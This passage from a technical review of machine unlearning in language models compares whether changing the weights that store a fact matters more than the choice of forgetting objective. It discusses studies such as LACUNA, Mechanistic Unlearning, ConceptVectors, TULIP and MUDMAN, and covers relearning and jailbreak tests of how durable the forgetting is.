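| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

The oracle mask did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. None of the differences in AUES or MU95 were close to significant (all p > 0.3). A repeat with NPO on 2,025 invented personal records from another benchmark, LUME, gave 0.473 for random vectors and 0.482 for the oracle (p = 0.44).

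The choice of objective mattered much more than the choice of mask. Averaged over the two masks, AUES ranged from 0.49 with refusals to 0.62 with NPO on Llama, a spread of about 0.13, and from 0.44 with RMU to 0.64 with NPO on OLMo, a spread of about 0.20. Swapping the mask changed AUES by an average of 0.018 or less for every objective and model. This comparison slightly overstates the objectives' relative effect, because the gap between the best and worst of four options tends to be larger than the gap between two. NPO and weighted gradient ascent, the two best objectives on both models, differed by only about 0.03.

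MU95 also supports the conclusion that the objective matters more than the mask on Llama, but barely does on OLMo. On Llama, the objectives differ by up to 4.7 and the masks by an average of at most 1.1. On OLMo, the figures are 1.0 and 0.7, and RMU, the worst objective by AUES, is the best by MU95. The conclusion therefore rests mainly on AUES.

Lee and colleagues ran no equivalence test, but their published means and standard deviations allow a rough one. If we treat the runs as independent, the two masks are equivalent within a margin of 0.04 in all eight AUES comparisons. That margin is about a third of the spread between objectives on Llama and a fifth on OLMo. The oracle could still have a small advantage.

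### Why the wrong vectors can do the job

These losses depend only on the final answer or, with RMU, a single layer, so training might never restore the right vectors even when they are free to change. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the loss with one that pulls the output of every MLP layer towards that of the retrained reference model. This is impossible in practice because nobody has the reference model, but it gives localisation the best chance of helping. On Llama, training random vectors reproduced the reference model's layer outputs about as well as training the oracle vectors did.

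The picture of an MLP layer as a memory makes this less surprising. Let sᵢ(x) be the coefficient on value vector i for an input x, and suppose planting adds dᵢ to each vector in the oracle set T. Unlearning in another set R then adds a change eⱼ to each of its vectors, and it cancels the planted knowledge at that layer if

Σ sⱼ(x) eⱼ (over R) = −Σ sᵢ(x) dᵢ (over T)

for every input x in the forget set. A tenth of the value vectors in this Llama model is about 1,400 per layer, which leaves a great deal of freedom to satisfy these equations approximately.

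However, the equations only have to hold for the inputs used in unlearning. A new phrasing or a little further training changes the coefficients, so the two sums may no longer cancel. Training the oracle vectors could instead set eᵢ = −dᵢ, which cancels for every input, but an ordinary forgetting loss does not require this. The two masks may therefore perform equally well on the forget and retain sets but differ in how easily the knowledge returns. Lee and colleagues ran no relearning test, so their experiment cannot show whether this happened.

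They also acknowledge that the planting is artificial. Step 2 needed learning rates 20 to 30 times those of step 1, so the planted changes may be unusually large. Ordinary training can spread a fact across attention layers and all the other weights, so the right place to change, if there is one, would look different.

### LACUNA: personal data in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues planted knowledge on a much larger scale and came to the opposite conclusion. Their testbed, LACUNA, consists of two OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They continued pretraining both models on 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with 3.4 billion tokens of articles, posts, questions and answers about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own non-overlapping mask of 5 percent of the eligible weights, which excluded the last two layers,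 the input embeddings and the normalisation layers. Text about a person could update only the weights in the mask of that person's group, while ordinary text updated the whole model.

Each mask is a random selection of individual weights from the attention and MLP layers, covering 5 percent of the eligible weights. Three groups of people form the forget set and three form the retain set, so each set takes up 15 percent. Masks of 1 or 2 percent were too small for the models to memorise the data reliably, and even with 5 percent they memorised less than models trained without masks. General benchmark scores barely changed, and a classifier could hardly tell masked weights from others by their statistics.

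Boglioni and colleagues then compared AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO with OracleGrad, which applies gradient difference only to the weights in the forget mask. The targets were e-mail addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers.

### What the precision scores measure

The precision AUC, where 0.5 means no preference for the forget mask, was 0.500 or 0.501 for AlphaEdit and MemFlex and between 0.512 and 0.516 for SimNPO. OracleGrad scored 0.910 to 0.915. It changes only weights inside the mask, and its score is below 1 only because some of those weights did not measurably change.

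The scores near 0.5 are weaker evidence about localisation than they seem. AlphaEdit edits one MLP weight matrix in each of five layers, and MemFlex selects whole modules. With scattered masks, every matrix and every module contains about the same share of planted weights, so choosing between them cannot help a method target the knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision within the edited components and found no improvement, but neither method is designed to single out individual weights. LACUNA shows that the methods miss knowledge scattered in this way. They might do better with knowledge that occupies whole neurons or layers, if ordinary models store any knowledge that way.

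SimNPO's slight preference does not single out the forgotten people. When Boglioni and colleagues counted the retained people's weights as inside the mask too, its AUC on e-mail addresses in the smaller model rose from 0.515 to 0.519. Suppose SimNPO changed the weights of both groups equally. Of the weights outside the forget mask, 15 in 85 belong to retained people and 70 in 85 to nobody, so the AUC for the forget mask alone should be

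(15/85) × 0.5 + (70/85) × 0.519 ≈ 0.516,

which is very close to the reported figure. SimNPO therefore seems to change planted weights slightly more than others without distinguishing whose data they hold.

### Forgetting and damage in LACUNA

The next table shows how much the model forgot under three of the methods and how its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed. The forgetting columns give the percentage of answer tokens that the model still predicts correctly when given the correct preceding tokens, so lower is better. The last three columns give the change in MMLU score in percentage points.

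| Model and field | Tokens left: MemFlex | Tokens left: SimNPO | Tokens left: OracleGrad | MMLU: MemFlex | MMLU: SimNPO | MMLU: OracleGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, e-mail | 36.8 | 17.7 | 1.6 | −1.5 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| 1B, phone | 1.5 | 1.7 | 6.3 | −1.9 | −2.6 | −0.9 |
| 1B, birth city | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 | −1.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 1B, licence | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.1 | −2.9 | −1.1 |
| 7B, e-mail | 1.6 | 9.8 | 1.6 | −1.5 | −28.8 | −1.5 |
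| 7B, phone | 9.9 | 1.1 | 11.0 | +0.2 | −30.8 | −0.4 |
| 7B, birth city | 0.3 | 4.4 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −26.8 | −1.3 |
| 7B, licence | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.6 | −25.1 | +0.7 |

OracleGrad caused more forgetting of e-mail addresses and birth cities than SimNPO. SimNPO caused more forgetting of phone numbers on both models, and the two methods were almost level on licence numbers. The paper's main text presents the e-mail results for the smaller model, where OracleGrad's lead over SimNPO is the largest of the eight comparisons.

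On the retain set, OracleGrad kept every answer token in all eight settings. SimNPO did so in seven but kept only 73 percent in the eighth, birth cities on the smaller model. MemFlex kept at least 97 percent, but this figure hides some damage, because a correct token can still rank first after losing most of its probability. MemFlex gave the correct retained answers an average probability of at most 34 percent, and below 2 percent in four settings, while OracleGrad stayed above 99 percent. AlphaEdit left general knowledge intact but failed at the main task, leaving 14 to 65 percent of the forget tokens and losing 15 to 59 percent of the retained ones. Boglioni and colleagues attribute this to the forget and retain questions sharing a format, which makes the two sets hard for AlphaEdit to separate.

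The most striking difference is in the larger model's MMLU scores, where SimNPO lost 25 to 31 points and OracleGrad lost at most 1.5. This is good evidence that OracleGrad as a whole is the safer method, but it does not show that knowing the right place is the reason. SimNPO could change the whole network for 200 passes over the data, and its learning rate on this model was twice OracleGrad's. Freezing a random 85 percent of the eligible weights might have prevented much of the damage.

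### Bringing the personal data back

To test whether the data could return, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models to answer questions about other invented people, whose data the models had memorised and never unlearned. They then asked 200 times for the forgotten data of each of 100 people, and counted the people for whom the model gave the right answer at least once. For e-mail addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large part of the forget set, SimNPO leaked less, and OracleGrad leaked the least.

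OracleGrad's advantage over SimNPO disappears for phone and licence numbers. The same few people's licence numbers leaked with both methods, which suggests that some items are hard to remove with either. MemFlex, usually one of the leakiest methods, leaked no phone numbers from the 7B model, although about a tenth of the answer tokens had survived unlearning.

The e-mail result also compares the methods at different levels of forgetting. Before any retraining, SimNPO had left 18 percent of the e-mail tokens in the smaller model and 10 percent in the larger, against OracleGrad's 1.6 percent in both. In the smaller model, it also left the full addresses with an average probability of 0.9 percent. An answer with that probability has an 84 percent chance of appearing at least once in 200 independent attempts, even without retraining. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO had removed roughly as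 much as OracleGrad or more, and it leaked no more. The difference in leakage may therefore reflect how much each method had lowered the answers' probability rather than how well it had located them in the model.

The attack was mild. It followed the procedure that had first taught the models to answer questions, which trains small added matrices in the last two layers. Those layers are outside every mask, so the attack could expose information that still reached them but could not rebuild anything in the planted weights.

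### Two oracles, two answers

The two studies reach opposite conclusions but do not contradict each other, because they made different comparisons. Lee and colleagues changed the mask and kept the objective fixed. Boglioni and colleagues compared complete methods, and OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its mask, its loss and its settings. They did not run gradient difference with a random mask or without a mask, so we cannot tell from their results which of these differences made OracleGrad better.

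The loss could matter a great deal here. SimNPO stops lowering an answer's probability once the answer has become unlikely, while the forget term in gradient difference keeps lowering it without limit. That would explain why OracleGrad drove the probability of the e-mail addresses closer to zero. Without a mask, this unlimited forgetting tends to ruin a model, so the mask may have helped mainly by containing the damage, which a random mask could also do. The methods also balanced forgetting and retaining differently. On the smaller model, the retain term had one-fifth of the forget term's weight in OracleGrad and one three-hundredth in SimNPO.

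MemFlex comes closest to a control with the same objective. It puts a negative weight on the forget loss and a positive one on the retain loss, which amounts to gradient difference applied in a different place. It forgot roughly as much as OracleGrad in seven of the eight settings, but it lowered the model's confidence in the retained answers and leaked more e-mail addresses. This favours the oracle mask, but MemFlex trained for only 20 passes over the data, compared with OracleGrad's 200, and used a higher learning rate and different weights on the two losses.

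The studies also differ in where the retained facts lie. In Lee and colleagues' models, the retain set had trained every weight, including the oracle vectors, so changing the oracle tenth was no safer for the retained facts than changing a different tenth. In LACUNA, the retained people have their own weights, which OracleGrad never changes. About 18 percent of the weights in a random mask drawn from outside the forget mask would belong to those people. LACUNA thus builds in the separation that localisation needs to protect other facts, but ordinary training may not produce it.

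Removing knowledge can damage a model even when training forces that knowledge into separate neurons. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), repeated texts could train only one set of MLP neurons, and all other texts could train only another. The longer the model had trained, the more deleting the first set damaged its predictions on new text. The rest of the network had apparently come to depend on those neurons. OracleGrad may have done little harm because it retrained its weights instead of deleting them, with a retain term guiding the change.

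The two experiments mask different units, but this probably does not explain the disagreement. Lee and colleagues masked whole value vectors, while LACUNA masks single weights scattered across nearly every neuron in the eligible layers. Any other random 15 percent of the weights would reach the same neurons, so compensation should be at least as easy as in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

The choice of test matters more. On extraction strength, the basis of AUES, MemFlex and OracleGrad had identical forgetting scores in every LACUNA field, apparently because both had reached the lowest possible score for such short answers. SimNPO's scores were the same or nearly the same. If LACUNA had used only that measure, it would also have found little difference in forgetting between changing the right weights and changing the wrong ones. OracleGrad stood out on other measures, including resistance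 to retraining, which Lee and colleagues did not test.

### Mask swaps that came later

Qian and colleagues used LACUNA's 7B model to compare ten ways of choosing which MLP value vectors may change, one of them random, while keeping the objective fixed. They ran each method 12 times with NPO and 12 times with SimNPO. Random selection ranked ninth with NPO and last with SimNPO. It lost to WAGLE, MemFlex and an activation rule under both objectives, although it had beaten all three on data derived from TOFU, as it had for Lee and colleagues.

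Those rules cannot have done best on LACUNA by targeting the planted weights, since each value vector contains about the same share of them. They must have selected vectors that were easier to use for unlearning. The loss also affected which vectors were easier to use. A rule based on causal effects ranked first with NPO and eighth with SimNPO, while a rule based on Fisher scores ranked eighth with NPO and second with SimNPO. The choice of mask can therefore affect the result even when no mask matches the storage location better than another.

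A smaller experiment by Qian and colleagues tests more directly whether a fact is best unlearned where it is stored. They planted invented facts in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, either in the model's own weights or in added LoRA matrices. A localisation score distinguished the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98. They then used NPO to unlearn 36 facts, trying each fact in both places with about the same number of trainable parameters. Unlearning through the LoRA matrices worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, and unlearning where the fact was stored worked better for only 17. If half of the facts were stored in each place, as the paired design suggests, then unlearning in the model's own weights never worked better for the facts stored there.

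This is strong evidence that the place where knowledge is stored can be a poor place to train when trying to remove it. However, a gradient step on LoRA's small matrices also changes the model differently from a step on the original weights, and one learning rate may not suit both. The outcome was again a balance of forgetting and damage after unlearning, with no attempt to bring the facts back.

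### The experiment that would decide

Testing each mask with each objective on models where the location of the stored knowledge is known would settle whether it matters more where a model is changed or how. The table shows which combinations researchers have already tried on the LACUNA models.

| Objective | Oracle mask | Random mask | Mask chosen by a rule | No mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Boglioni and colleagues | – | Boglioni and colleagues, Qian and colleagues | – |
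| NPO | – | Qian and colleagues | Qian and colleagues | – |
| SimNPO | – | Qian and colleagues | Qian and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |

No row has both an oracle mask and a random one. Adding the missing comparisons would require two kinds of random mask, each with as many weights in every matrix as the oracle mask. One kind would avoid the retained people's weights, and the other would include a proportional share of them. If only the second kind did worse than the oracle, the oracle's benefit would come from leaving the retained people's weights alone, not from changing the weights that hold the forgotten facts.

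The experimenters would need to give each combination of mask and objective the same number of tuning trials and several random seeds, compare the combinations at equal forgetting, and fix an equivalence margin in advance. For the relearning test, they would retrain all weights on some of the forgotten people and test on the rest. The baseline would be a model trained without any of these people. It matters especially for e-mail addresses, because a model can sometimes guess an address from a name.

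If forgetting lasts because updates are confined to where the knowledge is stored, models unlearned with the oracle mask should leak less than those unlearned with either random mask under every objective, including SimNPO. If OracleGrad is robust because gradient difference pushes the model without limit, a random mask with the same loss should resist retraining equally well. The oracle mask might also help with one loss but not another, in which case neither the mask nor the loss could be judged alone.

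An easier first step would be to run a relearning test on models built with Lee and colleagues' published code. Their oracle and random versions share an objective, a learning rate and nearly the same balance of forgetting and retention, so a clear difference in how much knowledge returned would have to come from where the model was changed.

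## Localising by mechanism: where a fact is looked up and where it is read out

In the planting experiments, researchers knew where the knowledge was because they had put it there. For facts learned in ordinary training, they have to infer the location from how the model recalls them. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) inferred these locations in three language models, changed only those locations, and tested whether the old facts came back.

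### Two stages of recall

Their masks are based on an account of factual recall that Geva and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues published separately in 2023. Suppose a model is given a question about which sport an athlete plays. In the first stage, fact lookup, several consecutive MLP layers add attributes of the athlete, including the sport, to the hidden state at the athlete's name. In the second stage, attribute extraction or read-out, later attention heads and MLP layers carry the sport to the end of the prompt and turn it into the next word.

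A model can use one lookup for several read-outs. For example, it can use the same attribute to complete a sentence or answer a multiple-choice question, but the form of the answer differs. An edit that blocks the read-out for one format may therefore leave the fact available in the other, while an edit that stops the lookup should remove it from both.

### Why effects on the output favour the read-out

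Causal tracing and attribution patching score each component by its effect on the model's answer. Guo and colleagues expected these methods to favour the read-out, because the lookup is spread over many layers. Suppose, for example, that four lookup layers each supply a quarter of the attribute, and one component reads it out for sentence completion. The first column of figures shows how strong the answer is when only the given part is restored in a run with a corrupted name. The other two columns show how strong the answer remains when that part is switched off in a normal run.

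| Part of the model | Restored alone: completion | Switched off: completion | Switched off: multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lookup layer | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All four lookup layers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Completion read-out | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When components are scored one at a time, the read-out ranks first because no lookup layer scores above 0.25. Switching off the read-out then passes an unlearning test in the completion format but does not change the model's multiple-choice answer.

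As expected, attribution patching gave its highest scores to later MLP layers in all three real models. Causal tracing was less consistent. Guo and colleagues counted how much of each stage the two rules selected for 16 facts, in a table whose parameter counts match Gemma-2-9B. Attribution patching selected 60 percent of the read-out MLPs and 9 percent of the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing selected 30 percent of the read-out MLPs and 36 percent of the lookup MLPs, so it did not favour the read-out on this model. On the other two models, it mostly selected read-out layers for the same kind of fact.

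### Finding the lookup layers

The three models were Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One of the two datasets lists 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. The other, CounterFact, pairs varied facts with false alternatives. Guo and colleagues located the lookup differently for each dataset.

For the athletes, Guo and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the sport from the activations after each layer. Accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models. They took the MLPs in those layers as the lookup mechanism. Some attention heads after layer 2 also affected how the models represented the sport, but they left these heads out.

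CounterFact answers don't fall into a few categories that a probe could learn, so the researchers used path patching. This technique corrupts the connection from one component to another and measures the change in the output. It took two steps:

1. They corrupted the direct path from each attention head and MLP to the output. Components with a large effect on the gap between the right and a wrong answer counted as the read-out.
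2. They corrupted the paths from the MLPs to that read-out. The MLPs whose corruption changed the gap most, by more than 0.02, counted as the lookup.

The second step avoids the problem in the small example, because it scores an MLP by what it supplies to the read-out.

Guo and colleagues then trained only the selected parts. Within each task, they used the same loss for every mask, combining terms for the target facts, other facts and ordinary text. The random masks and the masks from the lookup analysis, causal tracing and attribution patching all covered the same number of parameters. As further controls, they trained a random selection of MLPs, all MLPs, or the whole model. They tuned the learning rate for the lookup mask, causal tracing and the whole model, and reused one of those settings for each of the other conditions.

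### A large lead, mostly in replacing facts

Most of the tasks replaced a fact instead of removing it. In one, models were trained to give a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes. All masks did about equally well on the prompt used in training. On multiple-choice questions, models trained with the lookup mask gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models trained with the causal tracing mask or trained in full. They also gave the original answer least often.

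The 40-point lead is in how well a new fact carries over to another format, which unlearning does not require, since a model could fail to choose the new sport and still have lost the old one. The lead also depended on the task. When Guo and colleagues reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf, most masks performed about equally, though the lookup mask did slightly better in multiple choice. On CounterFact, edits made with the lookup mask carried over best to multiple-choice questions and caused slightly fewer unwanted changes to similar facts, but a random mask did better on rephrased prompts in one of the two tasks.

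Only one task removed facts without supplying replacements. In that task, the models had to forget that the basketball players played basketball. The forget loss was −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct sport. Its gradient with respect to the answer's logit is p, so it lowers the logit less as the answer becomes unlikely. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the first two columns cover the facts to be forgotten.

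| Weights that may change | Training prompt | Multiple choice | Retained facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

Attribution patching is the clearest case of suppression. Its model never gave the right sport on the training prompt but chose it in 77 percent of the multiple-choice questions. The random mask is not a useful control here, because its model had barely forgotten anything even on the training prompt. The learning rate for the random mask came from the causal tracing runs and may have been too low.

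The lookup mask's advantage over no mask is much smaller, 11 percent against 20. Guessing among four sports would give 25 percent, so a score of 11 suggests that the model was avoiding the answer "basketball", which it could do without having lost the fact. Training against the same answer for every player could easily teach this. The table is strong evidence against choosing weights by their effect on the output, but weaker evidence that the lookup layers are the best place to remove a fact.

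Guo and colleagues got a similar result by deleting weights instead of training them. They learned which weights to set to zero, and varied how many. Masks from causal tracing and attribution patching brought accuracy on the basketball prompts to zero with far fewer deleted weights, but only deletions in the lookup layers still worked when the questions were multiple choice. A read-out is apparently easy to break, which may be why ordinary training also tends to change it.

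### What came back, and what the probes read

For the relearning test, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. As much as 63 percent of the original knowledge returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers.

The researchers describe the random mask, the random MLPs, all MLPs and the whole model as "competitive" with the lookup mask on this test. Causal tracing therefore did badly at 63 percent, but the lookup mask's 20 percent does not set it apart from the other controls. That 20 percent is also below the third that a model would get by guessing among three sports. The edited models had learned false answers, and these may have survived the retraining, which would lower the score even if some trace of the true answer remained.

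Relearning was informative only in this task. When all players of a sport had been changed to golf, every model regained full accuracy, because retraining on half of the players reveals the answer for the rest. On CounterFact, no more than 7 percent returned with any mask, so the test could hardly distinguish between the masks.

Guo and colleagues also trained probes on the athletes whose sports had not changed and applied them to the edited ones. With masks from causal tracing and attribution patching, the probes still detected the original sport in early layers, at a peak of almost 100 percent. With the lookup mask, they detected the original sport least and the new one earliest. Part of this result follows from the positions of the masks, since editing later layers cannot change the activations in earlier ones. It still matters in practice because another read-out can use whatever the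 early layers supply. On Gemma-2-9B, training random MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model did about as well as the lookup mask.

The study never varied the loss within a task, so it cannot show whether location matters more than the objective. But it helps explain why Hase and colleagues found causal tracing to be a poor guide to editing. A method that scores parts of a model by their effect on the output may identify the wrong stage.

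### Do the vectors that hold a concept change?

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked at the stored content directly. They multiplied value vectors from the MLP layers by the model's output embeddings to score every token. If the highest-scoring tokens for a vector include "Harry", "Hog" and "wand", the vector probably promotes Harry Potter. GPT-4 rated how clear such patterns were, and they checked the best candidates by hand. They then added noise to each remaining vector and kept it only if the model's answers about its concept changed substantially while answers about five other concepts stayed similar.

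The result is ConceptVectors, a benchmark with 285 vectors, 105 from Llama 2 7B and 180 from OLMo 7B. After a concept is unlearned, the benchmark compares the concept's vector with the original vector, and the model's answers with its earlier answers. The table shows part of the results for Llama. Token overlap is the number of top tokens that the old and new vectors share, divided by the number of distinct tokens in their two lists. The last two columns measure word overlap with the original answers, where 1 means no change.

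| Method | Token overlap | Cosine similarity | Answers about the concept | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.195 | 0.298 |
| The same, MLP layers only | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.245 | 0.303 |
| MEMIT, trained for uncertain answers | 0.813 | 0.964 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Damage to the concept vector alone | 0.058 | 0.194 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

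The gradient-based methods changed the answers greatly but barely changed the vectors. Restricting NPO to the MLP layers, where the vectors are, made no difference. Evidently, training the right layers is not enough if the loss can be reduced without changing the vectors. MEMIT, a model-editing method like AlphaEdit, changed the vectors more and did less damage to other answers.

Damaging the one vector shows that it matters, since damaging a random concept vector left the answers nearly unchanged. But answers about the concept still overlapped by 0.53 with the originals, so other weights must hold part of the knowledge. The small effect on other answers was partly guaranteed in advance, because Hong and colleagues had kept only vectors whose damage spared other concepts.

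They then used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's restrictions, to test whether the intact vectors were still usable. For ten concepts in Llama, the average memory coefficient on the concept vector was 2.50 before unlearning and 2.14 after gradient difference. An automatically optimised jailbreak raised it to 3.51. Unlearning by training the model to prefer other answers lowered the coefficient more, to 1.42, and the same jailbreak raised it to 2.92. This agrees with the earlier experiment, in which restoring coefficients, but not value vectors, brought knowledge back.

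The concept vectors may not belong to the lookup stage. They lie in layers 12 to 27 of Llama's 32, well after the layers where Guo and colleagues saw the athletes' sports appear. The method also tends to select vectors that promote words in the output, and Hong and colleagues excluded early layers because the concepts there were too general. Different models and different kinds of knowledge may explain some of the difference in layers, but the two studies do not yet give a consistent account of where facts are stored.

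### Attempts to automate the search

Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers by hand, with a different procedure for each dataset. This approach will not scale easily to a deletion request that covers thousands of unrelated facts. A complete account of a large model's mechanisms would make such searches unnecessary, but it has proven difficult to obtain.

Several methods search for the relevant parts of a model automatically. *CLUE* (2025) extracts one circuit, or subnetwork, for the forget set and one for the retain set. A logic solver then sorts neurons into those that serve forgetting, those that serve retention and those in conflict. *CURE* (2026), which applies the idea to recommendation systems, points out that the best-known automated circuit search takes too much computation for modern language models, and suggests learned masks as a less demanding alternative. Other methods still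 use the older approach, causal tracing. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) picks its layers this way, averaging over 1,000 prompts. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, adds tests that transplant weights and measure interference, to check that the layers it finds also store the knowledge.

Circuits found by automatic search also need to be compared with a random selection. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, trained either the 800 weight matrices in a task's circuit or 800 random ones with the same split between attention and MLP layers. The circuit had no substantial advantage for arithmetic. In unlearning hazardous biology, it was slightly better than the random selection at both forgetting and preserving general accuracy. Accuracy on the forget questions fell to 26.4 percent with the circuit, 28.4 percent with random matrices and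 31.5 percent with no mask, where guessing gives 25 percent. Accuracy on general questions was 45.7, 44.1 and 46.7 percent respectively.

Chen and colleagues attribute the small benefit to circuits shifting during training, which makes a circuit extracted beforehand out of date. To support this, they trained a model without a mask, extracted its circuit afterwards, and used that circuit as the mask for a new run. This gave clearly better results on arithmetic, but for practical unlearning it would mean training twice. MLP circuits shifted less than attention circuits, which would favour removing facts over removing skills.

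TULIP, by Kim and colleagues, automates a related division for each input. It applies the model's output embeddings to the hidden state at each layer and finds the earliest layer from which the target token stays ranked first. It treats the layers up to that point as forming the answer and the rest as reading it out. Its forget loss is the squared cosine similarity between the hidden state at that layer and the target's output embedding. Because TULIP uses the hidden state at the last position in the text, its first stage includes both looking up the attribute and transferring it from the subject to that position.

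The boundary varied widely between inputs. Kim and colleagues then moved four established objectives to each input's boundary, on TOFU's 5 percent task with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Objective | Utility: usual place | Utility: boundary | Forget quality: usual place | Forget quality: boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.797 | 0.944 | 0.000000004 | 0.0001 |
| SimNPO | 0.875 | 0.940 | 0.003 | 0.112 |
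| RMU | 0.942 | 0.937 | 0.088 | 0.394 |
| NPO | 0.859 | 0.945 | 0.394 | 0.545 |
| TULIP's own | – | 0.937 | – | 0.997 |

The boundary improved forget quality for all four objectives and brought utility close to the retrained reference's 0.943. But with the place held fixed, forget quality still ranged from 0.0001 to 0.997 depending on the loss. Both choices therefore mattered in this experiment, but the loss produced most of the variation in forgetting. The experiment was run only once, and moving an output-based loss to an intermediate layer also changes what that loss measures. In repeated runs, TULIP's forget quality fell only from 0.89 to 0.81 on rephrased questions, but to 0.30 when the researchers stored the weights at 4-bit precision. These tests do not show how TULIP would perform under relearning.

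Knowledge may also enter before any MLP layer, through the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each word fragment at the model's input. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) edited these vectors with a method called EMBER. It breaks the embeddings into directions that small groups of tokens share, then subtracts the directions tied to a concept, such as the one "Hogwarts" shares with related words. They tested EMBER on 18 concepts, both alone and together with methods that change MLP layers.

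On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU lowered accuracy on questions about the concept to 22.8 percent alone and 22.2 percent with EMBER. After brief retraining on texts about the concept, accuracy rose to 70 percent without EMBER and 47 percent with it. With a method that deletes directions from both the MLP weights and the embeddings, accuracy rose only from 29 to 35 percent. An edit confined to MLP layers can evidently leave behind something that speeds up relearning, even if those layers do most of the lookup.

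Suslik and colleagues also tested whether choosing the right tokens was enough. They took the embeddings that EMBER edits and either replaced them with an average embedding or added random noise scaled to EMBER's edit. Accuracy on the concept fell from 84 percent to 70 percent with the average embedding and 77 percent with the noise, compared with 46 percent after EMBER alone. All three edits changed the same tokens, so most of EMBER's effect came from the direction of the change.

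## Selecting directions of change instead of parameters

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* reports that a language model made to unlearn that the capital of France is Paris also unlearned that the capital of Italy is Rome, about 75 percent as strongly. This side effect did not extend to false statements, such as Paris being the capital of Italy, and it barely reached languages with other alphabets. The researchers, who also developed the unlearning method MUDMAN, suspect that the model had mostly forgotten how to understand the English word "capital" in this context.

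*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) compares the gradients for different facts in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The gradient for a fact about France had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the gradient for a fact about Spain and Madrid. Its similarity was 0.54 with the gradient for the German translation of the fact about France, 0.16 with the gradient for the Russian translation, and about 0.1 with the gradients for unrelated facts, such as what salt contains.

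A mask on single weights has trouble separating two such similar facts. For each token, the gradient of an MLP weight matrix is the outer product g aᵀ, where a is the list of activations entering the matrix and g is the gradient at its output. The weight in row i and column j receives gᵢaⱼ, so if two facts share most of a and g, their gradient updates change mostly the same weights in the same proportions. Sondej and Yang showed this on part of one weight matrix by blocking the single weights whose update would have harmed the Italian fact. The harm to the Spanish fact was still 33 percent as large as the effect on a paraphrase of the French fact. Blocking whole rows and columns cut this to 5 percent.

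### Keeping only the changes that help the retain set

MUDMAN, which Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, combines a filter on single weights with two other techniques, meta-learning and normalisation. Meta-learning here means unlearning against a simulated attacker. The method repeats these steps:

1. At regular intervals, copy the model. The copy plays the attacker.
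2. Compute the retain gradient on the main model, add it to a running average, and take a step that lowers the retain loss.
3. Train the copy for one step on the forget set, so that it becomes better at the unwanted material.
4. Compute the gradient of the forgetting loss on the copy and scale it to a length of 1 (normalisation).
5. Set to zero every entry whose sign differs from that of the averaged retain gradient (disruption masking).
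6. Apply what remains to the main model.

Sondej and colleagues use the copy because they hypothesize that unlearning may switch knowledge off before erasing it, and that knowledge that is switched off can no longer be located with gradients. Training the copy would switch the knowledge on again.

Disruption masking protects the retain set because a small step of size η along the forget gradient changes the retain loss by about −η Σ g_f,i g_r,i. If the signs agree for every weight that moves, every product is positive and the retain loss falls. An older filter from continual learning, A-GEM, instead projects the forget gradient so that it is perpendicular to the retain gradient. Suppose a model has two weights, with a forget gradient of (4, 2) and a retain gradient of (−2, 1). Their dot product is −6, and the squared length of the retain gradient is 5, so the projection gives

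(4, 2) − (−6/5)(−2, 1) = (1.6, 3.2).

The table compares the filters. Its last two columns give the change in each loss, divided by the step size.

| Filter | Gradient used | Forget loss | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | −20 | +6 |
| Projection | (1.6, 3.2) | −12.8 | 0 |
| Disruption masking | (0, 2) | −4 | −2 |

Projection preserves much more of the forgetting than masking does, but masking leaves a safety margin on the retain set. In the MUDMAN experiments, projection helped but masking worked better. The margin may matter because the retain gradient is computed from a sample of texts and only approximates the real damage.

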